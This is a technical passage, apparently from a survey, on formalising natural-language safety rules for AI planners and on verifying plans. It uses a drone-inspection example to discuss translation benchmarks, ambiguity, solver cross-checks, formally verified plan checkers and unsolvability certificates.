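1. It turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and links between each fact and the objects it mentions.
2. It adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. With only two blocks, for example, the goal "A is on B" already implies that B is on the table.
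3. It tests whether the two graphs become identical when the objects in one are matched with those in the other.

Zuo and colleagues proved that this method accepts two files exactly when they describe equivalent problems, provided that both use the same domain file. The proof covers only the comparison between two formal files, so the benchmark's accuracy still depends on people having paired each description with the right reference file. A team with a new requirement has no reference file to compare against.

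### What newer tests measured

Models have improved since then, but most newer studies measure something other than equivalence. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of nearly 80 works, concludes that it is still uncertain whether files that parse and have solutions match what people wanted. It also cites evidence that language models are better at repairing syntax than meaning.

In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, mostly for video games and standard planning domains. Employees of their company wrote the goals informally, and more than half came from people with no PDDL experience. Each model received the domain file and a list of objects, so it had to write only the goal. The models were right 92–96% of the time.

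Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and a model scored a point for each of these that it declined to translate. Each model still wrote formulas for two to four of those 45 goals. This mistake is especially dangerous for a safety rule, because a formula that omits part of the rule looks as complete as a correct one. The mistake was much more common with an earlier prompt, before Balyo and colleagues added examples of reasons for declining.

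*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced NL-PDDL-Bench, which covers 13 domains. A program wrote its descriptions from the PDDL files with fixed templates, so they lack the vagueness of ordinary requests. Before training, 9.7% of the files from the small model Llama 3.1-8B that parsed contained a solvable problem. Training raised this to 80.1%, and feedback from a planner raised it to 80.7%. About 15% of the files still did not parse. Results also worsened as the number of objects grew. With about 40 objects, even with feedback, only about 64% of files parsed, and about 42% of those were solvable.

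Jiang and colleagues also measured how many facts the generated and reference files shared and whether the two led to similar plans, but neither measure establishes that the files are equivalent. Their feedback loop gives the model the reason a file has no solution, such as a missing road between two towns, and prompts it to make a small repair that preserves the task. Adding a road that the description mentioned corrects an omission, but adding one that does not exist makes an impossible delivery look possible. Someone should therefore compare each added fact with the original request.

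Laule and colleagues tested plans rather than files, so PDDLCoder's success rate of 89.6%, reported earlier, is the share of problems whose plan worked in a hidden simulator. Of the other 11 problems, two ended with no plan and nine with a plan that failed. Laule and colleagues do not claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals, because their descriptions allow several correct encodings. A working plan is useful evidence, but it tests only the actions and conditions it uses.

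The F1 score of 96.3% that Ramani and colleagues report for GPT-5 measures verdicts on plans, and a flawed formal model can still give the right verdict. F1 combines two rates: 99.4% of the plans that the system called valid were valid, and it recognised 93.3% of the valid plans. The scores also leave out cases without a usable result. Counting those cases as errors would lower the system's accuracy from 95.9% to about 89%.

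| Study | What counted as a success | Result | How a success could hide an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zuo and colleagues | The file matches a reference | 24.8% | The reference misreads the text |
| Balyo and colleagues | The goal is correct, or the model declines an inexpressible one | 92–96% | The model declines for the wrong reason |
| Jiang and colleagues | A planner can solve a file that parses | 80.7% | The file describes another solvable problem |
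| Laule and colleagues | The plan works in a simulator | 89.6% | The plan does not use the faulty rule |
| Ramani and colleagues | The verdict on the plan is right | F1 of 96.3% | The flaw does not change this verdict |

These figures don't measure how much translation has improved since 2024, because the tests differ in what the model had to write, how vague the text was, and what counted as success. A fair comparison would run current models on the Planetarium problems with the original equivalence test.

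Reference answers can be wrong too. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates prose into temporal logic for finite traces, removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its software then scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets. Those scores show that translation works well when a sentence has one clear meaning, but the filtering removed many of the sentences that cause trouble in practice.

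### How errors add up over many rules

A specification usually contains many rules, and one wrong rule can let an unsafe plan through. Suppose the drone's manual has 24 rules and a language model translates each one correctly with a probability of 96%, the best score in Balyo and colleagues' test. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 24 are right is

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

For a 95% chance that all 24 are right, each translation would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

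Errors are unlikely to be independent. If the manual uses "reserve" in six rules, a model that misreads the word may get all six wrong. Clustering makes a perfect specification more likely, up to 96% if all the errors always occurred together. The expected number of wrong rules is 24 × 0.04, or about one, whether or not the errors cluster.

Longer documents make the problem worse. AWS software turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules. At an error rate of 4%, about 59 of them would be wrong. Some of these errors would only make the specification too strict, and people would notice when the checker rejected good plans. Errors that make it too lenient are harder to notice because everything seems to work.

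### Comparing several translations with a solver

One way to find errors is to translate the same text several times and have a solver compare the resulting formulas. For each pair, the solver searches for a situation that one formula allows and the other forbids. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent, even if they look different.

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe an AWS service that uses this idea to check a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) had published an earlier version under the same title. The service works as follows:

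1. A language model translates the policy into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct.
2. Three language models separately translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. An SMT solver tests how many of the three translations support the same claim. By default, all three must agree.
4. If they do, the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.

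An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-answer pairs, three times each, with policies that no person had corrected. Using three translations, the service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions. The researchers define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, which gives 99.4%. With one translation, the service wrongly approved 27 answers and soundness was 98.4%. Using three translations instead of one also reduced the share of correct answers that the service approved, from 28.0% to 14.9%.

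This use of "soundness" differs from the usual one, in which a sound checker never accepts a plan that violates the specification. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, so the share of approvals that were wrong is more informative for someone deciding whether to rely on an approval. That share was 5.6% (10 out of 179) with three translations and 7.8% with one. Even the lower rate would be far too high for a drone or a hospital.

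An and colleagues chose their measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often to expect a wrong approval. They also argue that the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the case to a person. In a test with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

The three models translate only the customer's question and the answer. The service translates the policy only once, so even if the models agree, the solver may check the answer against a wrong rule. For a safety-critical plan, the written rules also need multiple translations that are compared with each other.

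Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, made that comparison for 64 requirements of a dialysis machine. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times, and for 12 of the 64, the translations differed in meaning. Two requirements set limits for air detection, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and one for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on which limit applies at exactly 200 mL/min. In another case, the text gave a temperature range, and the translations differed on whether it included 33°C and 40°C. The solver found these values automatically.

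Agreement between translations is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may produce one reading of an ambiguous sentence much more often than another. Suppose it produces reading A of the reserve rule 80% of the time. Five independent attempts would then all agree about 33% of the time, and reading B would go unnoticed. At 95%, they would all agree about 77% of the time. Using models from different companies may help, but they were trained on much of the same text and may produce the same reading most often.

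Translations can also share an error because the formal language can't express part of a requirement. Hall and Eiers used logical formulas about the machine's current state, with no operators for time. They acknowledge that these formulas only approximated requirements such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped". If all five translations made the same approximation, they would pass the comparison despite the error.

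### Choosing a safe rule when translations disagree

When translations disagree, choosing the most common one is simplest, but it may be too lenient. Acar and Goldweber argue that a rule used to reject plans only has to be sufficient for what the person meant, not equivalent to it. A rule is sufficient if every plan it accepts is also acceptable under the intended meaning. Whether the drone's operator meant A or B, enforcing B is safe. However, the checker then rejects the plan that ends at the pad, which the operator may have wanted to allow.

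The direction is reversed for a rule that a proof assumes, because the rule must be no stronger than the guarantee behind it. If a supplier guarantees that the battery starts with at least 95 units, a proof may safely assume at least 90, but not at least 100.

Acar and Goldweber's software has a language model write several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them from strict to lenient. The search starts with the strictest candidates that the model judges sufficient. It moves to a more lenient candidate only if the model judges that the extra cases this candidate allows also satisfy the requirement. For the drone, the search would start with B. Before it could move to A, the model would have to judge whether the operator's rule permits plans in which the charge stays at 20 or more but the drone cannot always get home with 20.

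If the model wrongly rejects them, the software keeps B and the drone loses some useful plans. If it wrongly accepts them, the software moves to A and may let an unsafe plan through. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the chosen rule is sufficient as long as the model never wrongly accepts a step. The proof cannot establish that condition because it concerns English text.

In a study of 20 security rules, experts judged the software's choice of translation safe for all 20. Choosing the largest group of equivalent translations gave unsafe results for five rules, and having a language model pick the most consistent translation gave unsafe results for two. When the model judged each candidate separately, without the ordering, the result was unsafe for five rules, and for six others the model rejected every candidate. The ordering therefore seems to help, probably because questions about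 the difference between two formulas are easier than questions about a whole formula.

Twenty successes are too few to show that failures are rare, since the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 14%. In a further test with 152 statements, a language model flagged suspicious choices and the researchers inspected those by hand. They found three unsafe ones, but there may have been more among the choices the model did not flag.

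### Translating the formula back into prose

A formula that few people can read is easier to review if a program translates it back into ordinary language. For reading A, the result might be "The charge must never fall below 20 units." An operator who meant reading B may then notice the mistake. A fixed template is safer for this translation than a language model, which could hide an error in the formula. AWS's service uses templates such as "if … then …" for its rules.

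Some teams also automate this review. In Hall and Eiers' version, a language model translates the formulas into prose and then back into new formulas, and a solver tests whether the old and new formulas are equivalent. All 64 dialysis requirements passed. For a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, 135 of 144 requirements passed at first. The other nine had mistakes such as a missing "else" branch or mixed-up alarm values, and one round of repairs fixed them.

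This round trip finds careless errors but cannot detect a wrong reading, because the second translation doesn't use the operator's original words. If the model chose A, the new prose describes A clearly and the second translation gives A again. A perfect score therefore shows only that the model can translate its own prose consistently. A person or another comparison is still needed to check that prose against the original requirement.

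### Testing the formula on labelled examples

Experts who cannot read temporal logic can often decide whether a particular plan is acceptable. A team can therefore collect plans, have experts label each one "allowed" or "forbidden", and check the plans against the formal rule. The rule is too lenient if it accepts a forbidden plan and too strict if it rejects an allowed one.

The choice of examples matters more than their number. A thousand return flights would not distinguish A from B, but one flight to the pad at P3 does. Solvers can find such examples because, when two formulas are not equivalent, they return a situation that distinguishes them. AWS's service also uses a solver to generate test cases from a policy, so that people can compare the formal result with what they expected.

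Experts have to supply the labels independently of the translation. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a method in which the language model writes the concrete examples itself and a solver tests the general formula against them. This can expose a formula that contradicts the model's interpretation. But if the model misinterprets "reserve", its examples will probably contain the same mistake.

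*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) goes further for software by proving that a formal specification fits a set of tests. But it warns that the whole process is not a complete proof about the original program, because nobody has formally verified all of the translations. For the drone, a proof that the rule fits 50 labelled plans would not show that it is right for a new kind of mission.

Consistency tests are a weaker substitute for examples. Hall and Eiers changed each of the 64 requirements, one at a time. One change reversed the rule that the machine must disconnect the patient and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C. Every altered set was still free of contradictions. The solver detected 63 of the 64 changes by comparing the altered rules with the originals. But a team translating its requirements for the first time has no correct originals to compare with.

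### Asking the person who wrote the requirement

If a solver finds a case on which two translations disagree, software can turn it into a question for the operator, such as "The drone lands at P3 with 35 units. From there it could reach base with only 10 left. Is this allowed?" This is easier to answer precisely than "What do you mean by reserve?" A "no" rules out translation A, and the plan becomes a labelled example for later tests.

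Acar and Goldweber's method also describes all the undecided cases in a formula, which for the drone would be "A and not B". In one of their examples, the payment service needs two independent layers of protection. The candidate formulas combine certificates with either a signed token or a list of approved network addresses. The undecided cases are those with certificates and some other second layer, so the software can ask whether any independent layer is acceptable.

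Someone with authority over an ambiguous requirement has to decide which reading is intended. Hall and Eiers had a language model rewrite the 12 ambiguous requirements until all five translations agreed, and only then presented the text to a user. None of the 64 requirements was then ambiguous by their test, but the model had chosen between the readings. If it decided that an alarm should sound above 40°C when the engineers meant at 40°C, the rewritten requirement would be unambiguous but wrong. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures whether a translation is faithful.

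Questions can only concern differences between the candidate translations. If every candidate formula contains reading A, no solver will produce the question about the pad. Models could search explicitly for other readings instead of relying on random variation, and engineers could add readings that have caused accidents before.

### Reviewing each clause

The most direct check is for a person to compare every sentence of the requirement with its formal version. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announces a feature that links each rule and variable to the passage it came from, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the document for it. These links won't reveal a sentence that the model skipped, so the reviewer also has to go through the text and confirm that every requirement has a rule.

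Splitting the translation into two steps can make it easier to review. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses a neural network to turn the sentence into an intermediate form, then applies fixed rules to convert that form into temporal logic while preserving its structure. If the rules are correct, a reviewer can concentrate on the first step, where the meaning could change.

Human correction improved the results in a small case study by An and colleagues, who translated an airline's refund policy into formal rules and tested them on 62 statements and question-answer pairs. Before people revised the rules, the service wrongly approved two answers and recognised 25% of the correct ones. After several hours of revision, it approved no wrong answers and recognised 45.5% of the correct ones. The reviewers had used some of the test cases during the revision, but about a third were new.

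The reviewers also found problems in the policy itself. It offered a refund if the departure was at least five hours late but did not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it. One clause denied a refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, while another, much later in the document, allowed one for passengers whom the airline had refused to board. Each clause had a reasonable translation, but the resulting rules contradicted each other. A reviewer who checks one sentence at a time can easily miss this contradiction, but the solver detected it when a test question involved both rules.

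Review time grows with the length of the document. At two minutes per rule, one reviewer would need about 49 hours for the 1,467 rules from the 274-page document. Reviewers also get tired and may start to approve formulas that look plausible. It makes sense for them to start with the rules whose translations disagree, but a safety-critical specification still needs a complete review, because all the translations of a rule can share a mistake.

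### Will better language models close the gap?

Better models will probably remove many of the remaining errors, such as missing facts, wrong object names and dropped conditions, because the meaning of the text is clear in these cases. Current models are stronger than those in most of the studies above, and An and colleagues expect their service to improve as models do. Missing vocabulary may also become less of a problem. *NeuroSTAR* found it to be the main obstacle in translating driving law, because a formula can only mention facts that have a defined symbol. A capable model could propose the missing symbols, though someone would then have to connect them to measurements.

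Giving the model more context can settle some ambiguities too. In Acar and Goldweber's payment example, only one of the rule's candidate meanings remains once the context includes the requirement that the service follow the security standard for card payments. The same sentence stays ambiguous in the example with two layers of protection. The drone's manual, the aviation rules and the records of past flights might likewise show that "reserve" always refers to the flight home.

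But even a skilled translator can't recover a decision that nobody has made. The operator may have written "keep a reserve of 20" when every flight ended at base, where A and B agree, and never thought about a pad at P3. The sentence then has no correct translation for the new flight. A model that chooses B is setting the operator's safety policy, even if B is a sensible choice.

Accuracy on clear sentences will become less informative as models approach 100%. Future benchmarks should also include requirements that experts agree are ambiguous, and measure how often a model detects the ambiguity and generates a useful question about it. Balyo and colleagues' test is a step in this direction because it gives credit for declining. However, it does not examine the explanations in the models' output, so a model can score well without identifying what is unclear.

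Asking about every possible ambiguity would make the system unusable, since almost any sentence has some strange reading. A reasonable limit is to ask only when a plan that the machine might carry out would pass under one plausible reading and fail under another. The reserve rule has met this condition only since the operator built the pad. Until the operator answers, the safer choice is to enforce B and reject the flight.

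## Checking the plan and trusting the checker

Once every rule has a formal meaning, checking the drone's plan is mechanical. The checker goes through the actions in order, tests each action's preconditions and computes the next state. It also checks that every state satisfies the safety rules and that the last state satisfies the goal.

### The drone's plan, state by state

The language model proposed the route P1, P2, P3, base. Suppose the operator has chosen the landing rule □(base → charge ≥ 20), which requires the drone to have at least 20 units of charge whenever it is at base.

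| Step | Charge the step needs | Charge afterwards | Landing rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start at base | – | 100 | Holds |
| Fly to P1 | 20 | 80 | Holds |
| Inspect P1 | 5 | 75 | Holds |
| Fly to P2 | 15 | 60 | Holds |
| Inspect P2 | 5 | 55 | Holds |
| Fly to P3 | 15 | 40 | Holds |
| Inspect P3 | 5 | 35 | Holds |
| Fly to base | 25 | 10 | Broken |

The drone has 35 units, enough for the last flight, which needs 25. The checker rejects the plan because the flight leaves the drone at base with only 10 units.

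A helpful checker reports the step, the charge and the rule, which gives the language model something to work with. Suppose the model now proposes to return to base after P2, recharge, and make a second trip to P3. An engineer first has to add recharging to the domain model, as an action that requires the drone to be at base and sets its charge to 100. The new plan has nine steps:

| Step | Charge afterwards |
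| --- | --- |
| Fly to P1, inspect it | 80, then 75 |
| Fly to P2, inspect it | 60, then 55 |
| Fly to base | 35 |
| Recharge | 100 |
| Fly to P3, inspect it | 75, then 70 |
| Fly to base | 45 |

The lowest value is 35, at the first landing, so the checker accepts the plan. The plan would also pass under every other reading of "reserve" discussed so far, so the operator could approve this flight without settling the ambiguity.

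The new action also creates a loophole in the PDDL version of the rule, which put "charge ≥ 20" into the goal and so covers only the last state. If the rejected plan has "recharge" added at the end, the drone still lands with 10 units, but the goal holds because the last state has a charge of 100. The plan still violates the temporal formula, which applies to every state, including the landing. Adding an action to a domain model can therefore weaken a rule that nobody has edited, so the team should review all the rules whenever the model changes.

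### Overlapping actions and rules about the whole flight

When actions take time and overlap, the checker first has to put their starts and ends in order. Abdulaziz and Koller's checker does so in four steps:

1. It lists every moment at which an action starts or ends.
2. At each of these moments, it places the starts and ends that occur then, and rejects the plan if any two of them interfere.
3. Between each moment and the next, it places a test of every condition that a running action needs throughout.
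4. It goes through the resulting list from the beginning, as it would for a plan without durations.

Suppose the drone charges from minute 0 to minute 10 and needs the power to stay on. A technician switches the power off at minute 6 and on again at minute 8. The list of moments is 0, 6, 8 and 10, and the test between 6 and 8 fails. A checker that tested the power only when charging starts and ends would accept the plan.

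A plan with k actions has at most 2k such moments and 2k − 1 gaps between them, so it needs at most k(2k − 1) of these tests. For 100 actions, that is at most 19,900 tests, which is little work for a computer. One test per gap is enough because true-or-false facts change only when an action starts or ends. A battery that drains steadily during a flight breaks this assumption, so the checker would have to find the lowest charge within each gap.

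Checking temporal rules over a single trace also takes little computation. Checking a formula with 50 parts against a trace of 10,000 states would take only half a million of the small evaluations described earlier.

### Branching plans

A branching plan, such as He and colleagues' airline plan, can produce many traces, and all of them must satisfy the rules. Listing the paths one by one soon becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row give more than a million paths, and a loop can give infinitely many.

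A model checker is a program that explores states instead of paths. If two paths reach the same state, the same things can happen afterwards, so the checker explores that state only once. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) used a model checker on short robot plans written in Python. The software turns each "if" and "while" into states and transitions, combines the result with a model of the surroundings, and tests the combination against rules such as "yield to pedestrians". The test took less than 0.1 seconds per plan.

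This works until there are too many states, a problem known as state explosion. At a million states per second, a program could visit every state of a 20-pylon mission in about 37 minutes, but a 30-pylon mission would take more than a month. A plan may allow only a small part of these states, which is one reason checking a plan can stay feasible for missions far too large to explore in full.

Another approach checks logical formulas instead of listing states. Software derives these formulas, called verification conditions, from the text of the plan. Each one must be true for the plan to satisfy its rule, so an SMT solver looks for values that make it false.

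Suppose the drone may take off without a full battery. It flies directly to P2, inspects it and reads its charge, c. If c is at least 60, it continues to P3, inspects that pylon and returns, which uses 45 units. Otherwise it flies straight home, which uses 20. The landing rule gives one condition for each branch:

- c ≥ 60 → c − 45 ≥ 20
- c < 60 → c − 20 ≥ 20

For the longer route, the solver might return c = 60, which would leave the drone with 15 when it lands. Raising the threshold from 60 to 65 fixes this. For the direct return, the solver might return c = 39, which would leave the drone with 19. No threshold fixes this, because the drone's charge is already too low when the drone reads it. The drone needs at least 40 at that point, and the outward flight and inspection use 25, so the plan is safe only if the drone takes off with at least 65. With that precondition and the new threshold,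 the two formulas hold for every possible charge.

Proving a loop safe requires an invariant, a fact that remains true however often the loop runs. Suppose the drone retakes a blurred photograph of P2 as long as its charge c is at least 45, and then goes home. Each retake uses 5 units. The invariant is c ≥ 40. The solver has to confirm that the invariant holds before the first retake, given the take-off condition; that each retake preserves it, because 45 − 5 = 40; and that it guarantees enough charge for the flight home, because 40 − 20 = 20. These three checks prove the loop safe for any number of blurred photographs.

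Finding a suitable invariant is often the hard part. A language model can suggest one without weakening the guarantee, because the solver will not confirm an invariant that fails any of the three conditions. If the solver runs out of time, the team has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Plans without branches can be much longer, like GPT-5's 1,729-step lift plan, which VAL confirmed.

### Faulty plans that VAL accepted

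A checker is a program too, so it can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich compared their own checker with two others and found errors in both VAL, which is written in C++, and INVAL, which Patrik Haslum wrote in Common Lisp to follow PDDL's definition closely.

The most serious error was in how VAL compared facts. In one example, an action requires the fact "P OA OB". The state contains a different fact, "P O AOB", but VAL treats the requirement as satisfied. The two facts have the same letters in the same order and differ only in where the spaces fall. If a drone flight requires a permitted route from "mast" to "eastpad", and the only permitted route runs from "masteast" to "pad", a checker with this error could accept a flight along a forbidden route.

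VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 (about 8%) of the plans from planning competitions. These errors are less dangerous because at worst they cause a delay or the loss of a plan. INVAL could run forever if the type declarations were circular, such as when pylons were declared a kind of mast and masts a kind of pylon. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all the bugs to the developers, so newer versions may not have them.

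The competition plans did not reveal the false acceptances. The plans came from Fast Downward, a mature planner, and almost all of them were correct, so they gave the checker few chances to accept an incorrect one. Even a large set of faulty plans would have missed this error unless some of the names happened to run together in the way that triggers it.

A false acceptance can also affect later work. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) trains language models on planning problems. When the task is only to find a valid plan, it counts a plan as correct if VAL accepts it. If VAL accepts a faulty plan, the training rewards the model for writing it.

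### A short definition and fast code

Anyone writing a plan checker usually has to choose between code that people can compare with the definition of a valid plan and code that runs fast. INVAL is closer to the definition but slow, while VAL is fast but hard to inspect. Abdulaziz and Lammich avoided this choice by writing their checker twice in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

The version for human readers is a mathematical definition of a valid plan. It may use sets of any size and phrases such as "there is a final state in which the goal holds", even though a computer cannot run them directly. This makes it short:

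| Part of the definition | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle/HOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applying an action | 75 lines | 23 lines | 3 lines |
| Testing whether an action is allowed | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| Testing whether an action is well formed | 87 | 77 | 25 |
| Deciding whether a plan is valid | 224 | 163 | 50 |

The comparison is only indicative because the three programs support different features.

The other version is designed to run fast. It replaces the definition's sets with balanced trees, which are quick to search, and fills in each action's objects once instead of twice. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that the fast version accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the short definition. Isabelle then exported the fast version as an ordinary program. Anyone who wants to know what the checker accepts can read the definition instead of the optimised code.

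The longest checking times, in seconds, for three groups of competition plans on which none of the checkers crashed were:

| Domain | Plans | VAL | Verified checker | INVAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistics | 406 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.360 |
| Rover | 70 | 0.088 | 0.116 | 0.856 |
| Visitall | 70 | 0.528 | 1.304 | 50.992 |

The verified checker is roughly as fast as VAL, which is unusual. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than its unverified counterpart.

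No proof can show that the 50-line definition expresses what PDDL's designers meant. Abdulaziz and Lammich reduced the risk of a mismatch by proving several theorems about the definition. One shows that carrying out a well-formed plan never produces a fact with undeclared objects or the wrong types. Another connects the definition to an independent account of planning that Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1987.

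The parser that reads the PDDL files and the code that displays the result are also unproved, so they belong to the trusted base. If the parser dropped the word "not" from a precondition, the checker would give a correct verdict about a different problem from the one in the files.

Abdulaziz and Koller used the same method for plans with durations. The original definition of PDDL 2.1 reads much like a checking procedure, so they wrote a simpler definition and proved it equivalent to a step-by-step version close to the original. In tests on plans from the 2014 planning competition, their checker was always slower than VAL but never took more than a second. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* has a similar checker, written in Lean, for basic PDDL without durations. If it accepts a list of actions, a theorem guarantees that the corresponding PDDL plan is valid, though the step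 from Lean back to PDDL is proved only on paper.

The project page of Abdulaziz, Schäffeler and colleagues also lists verified programs for problems in which actions have random outcomes. These programs look for the policy, a choice of action for each state, with the best expected result. A policy with a good expected result can lead to a bad outcome on a particular run, so a team with an absolute safety rule would still have to check every possible outcome.

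### When no safe plan exists

The claim that no safe plan exists is hard to support, whereas a valid plan is its own certificate. The claim can matter just as much as a plan, because an operator who is told that no route keeps the reserve may cancel the inspection or lower the reserve. If the claim is false, lowering the reserve creates an unnecessary risk.

Planners do make such false claims. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, tested Madagascar, an established planner that turns the question "Is there a plan of at most h steps?" into a logical formula. The formula should have a solution exactly when such a plan exists. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that their own translation has this property, then compared it with Madagascar's at step limits including 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, where one step may contain several actions. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar's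 formula had no solution even though a short enough plan existed.

Their verified translation is a useful reference but not yet a replacement. It builds the whole formula in memory and often exceeded the 4 GB limit. In one delivery domain, it led to a plan for only 2 combinations of problem and step limit, compared with 78 for Madagascar. Proving that no plan of up to 100 steps exists doesn't rule out longer plans, unless someone also proves that any solvable version of the task has a plan within that limit.

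#### A certificate for the drone

A certificate that no plan exists has to cover every possible plan. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) explains a method by Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert that does this with a set of states. The set must contain the starting state and no goal state, and no action may lead out of it. Any sequence of actions from the starting state therefore stays inside the set and never reaches a goal.

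The drone's original mission, without recharging, has a certificate of this kind. For each location and each combination of inspected pylons, let the "need" be the least charge that would complete the mission from there and bring the drone home. At the start the need is 90, made up of 75 for flights and 15 for inspections. The set consists of all states in which the charge is at most the need plus 10:

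- The starting state belongs to the set, because 100 = 90 + 10.
- No goal state belongs to it. At the goal the need is 0, so a state in the set has a charge of at most 10, and the goal requires 20.
- No action leads out of it. An action that uses k units lowers the charge by k and the need by at most k.

The certificate is a list of 32 needs, one for each combination of the 4 locations and 8 sets of inspected pylons. A checker compares neighbouring entries, regardless of how they were calculated. If the domain model includes a charger at base, the certificate correctly fails, because recharging leads out of the certificate's set of states.

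With 30 pylons, the same list would have about 33 billion entries. A formula might replace the list for a simple row of pylons, and Eriksson and colleagues' certificates are short for large classes of problems. But no method can give short certificates for all impossible tasks unless NP equals PSPACE, which most computer scientists do not expect. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check quickly.

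#### An error in a certificate checker

Certificates help only if the program that checks them is correct. While building a checker in Lean, Nicodemus found a critical bug in Helve, Eriksson's C++ checker for these certificates. One rule requires Helve to test whether every action in set A also belongs to set B. A wrong variable name made Helve load B twice and compare it with itself, so the test always passed.

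A certificate could exploit this by stating that all the task's actions belong to the empty set. The task would then appear to have no actions, and so no way to leave the starting state. Helve's other restrictions block the simplest version of this false proof, but Nicodemus writes that modified versions would work for specific tasks.

*Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, the project's page in Lean's Reservoir package index, describes the Lean checker as implemented and formally verified. The checker was unfinished, however, when Nicodemus defended the thesis in January 2026. Nicodemus had proved the underlying proof system sound and complete, but the code for representing sets of states was missing. The checker also relied on Fast Downward to convert the PDDL files into a simpler format, so an error in that conversion could make a correct certificate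 apply to the wrong task.

#### Impossible tasks with durations

Wang and Abdulaziz certify when a planning problem with durations has no solution. In one of their examples, a worker has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar with a single match, which burns for five seconds. Each repair takes two seconds, and the worker has only one free hand, so the repairs must be done one at a time. They would take six seconds, so no plan exists.

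Their software reaches this verdict in four stages:

1. An ordinary program replaces the variables in the PDDL actions with the actual objects, such as the match and each fuse.
2. A verified program turns the result into a network of timed automata, with one automaton per action and another for the start and the goal.
3. TChecker, an unverified model checker, searches for a way to reach the goal and writes a certificate if it finds none.
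4. A verified program checks the certificate.

The translation has to ensure that the match stays lit while the worker mends a fuse. For each fact, it counts the running actions that need it, and an action can make the fact false only when the count is zero. The automata test numerical conditions less strictly, only at the start and end of an action, so they may allow something that the real rules forbid, as with the drone's interrupted charging. This is harmless here because Wang and Abdulaziz proved that the automata can reach the goal whenever a valid plan exists. If they cannot reach it, no valid plan exists. The only drawback is that the software will fail to recognise some impossible tasks.

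The trusted base includes the program that fills in the objects, the PDDL parser, Isabelle's core, the compiler and the hardware. TChecker is not part of it, because the last stage would reject a faulty certificate.

Wang and Abdulaziz tested the software on 397 tasks without a solution, with a limit of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory for each:

| Program | Tasks proved impossible | Verified in Isabelle/HOL |
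| --- | --- | --- |
| nuXmv | 146 | No |
| TAMER, better of two versions | 112 | No |
| OPTIC | 106 | No |
| Wang and Abdulaziz | 75 | Yes, apart from the trusted parts |
| UPPAAL | 66 | No |

The verified software gave no answer for 322 tasks, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. The tasks closest to the drone's involve battery-powered robots that carry pallets. The software certified 68 of 240 tasks in one set of these, but none of 128 in another, where the batteries were larger relative to the energy needed to move. A larger battery allows the robots more actions, so there are more states to rule out.

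State explosion sets in abruptly. One match-and-fuse task took 0.55 seconds and needed a certificate of less than 1 MB, while the next took 427 seconds and needed 835 MB. Teams that use such software should therefore expect it to return "unknown" often, which is not evidence that a safe plan exists.

Language models wrote much of the 43,200-line proof. People wrote about half of it, but Claude models wrote more than 99% of the part that deals with numbers. Authorship hardly matters for the proofs, because Isabelle checks every step. It matters more for the definitions, because a wrong definition can make a correct proof irrelevant. The models also wrote the roughly 800 lines that define what numerical conditions and effects mean, and a human reviewer should read those lines most carefully.

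### Learned checkers and probabilities

All the checkers described so far need formal rules. Yang and colleagues' RepV is a learned checker that accepts rules in ordinary language. A language model judges whether the plan follows the rule and explains its verdict. A small neural network then uses the plan and the explanation to predict whether a formal model checker would have given the same verdict. If it predicts a different one, RepV reverses the language model's answer.

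Yang and colleagues trained the network on 400 plans that a model checker had labelled. In one later test, a plan for crossing a junction had to follow a rule to avoid pedestrians. The language model classified the plan as breaking the rule. RepV gave a 97.1% probability that this classification was wrong, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied.

RepV's verdicts matched the model checker's at least 95% of the time for a simulated car and a wheeled robot. For a legged robot and a drone, which were not in the training data, they matched at least 90% of the time. Each of the four tests used 40 plans and five rules.

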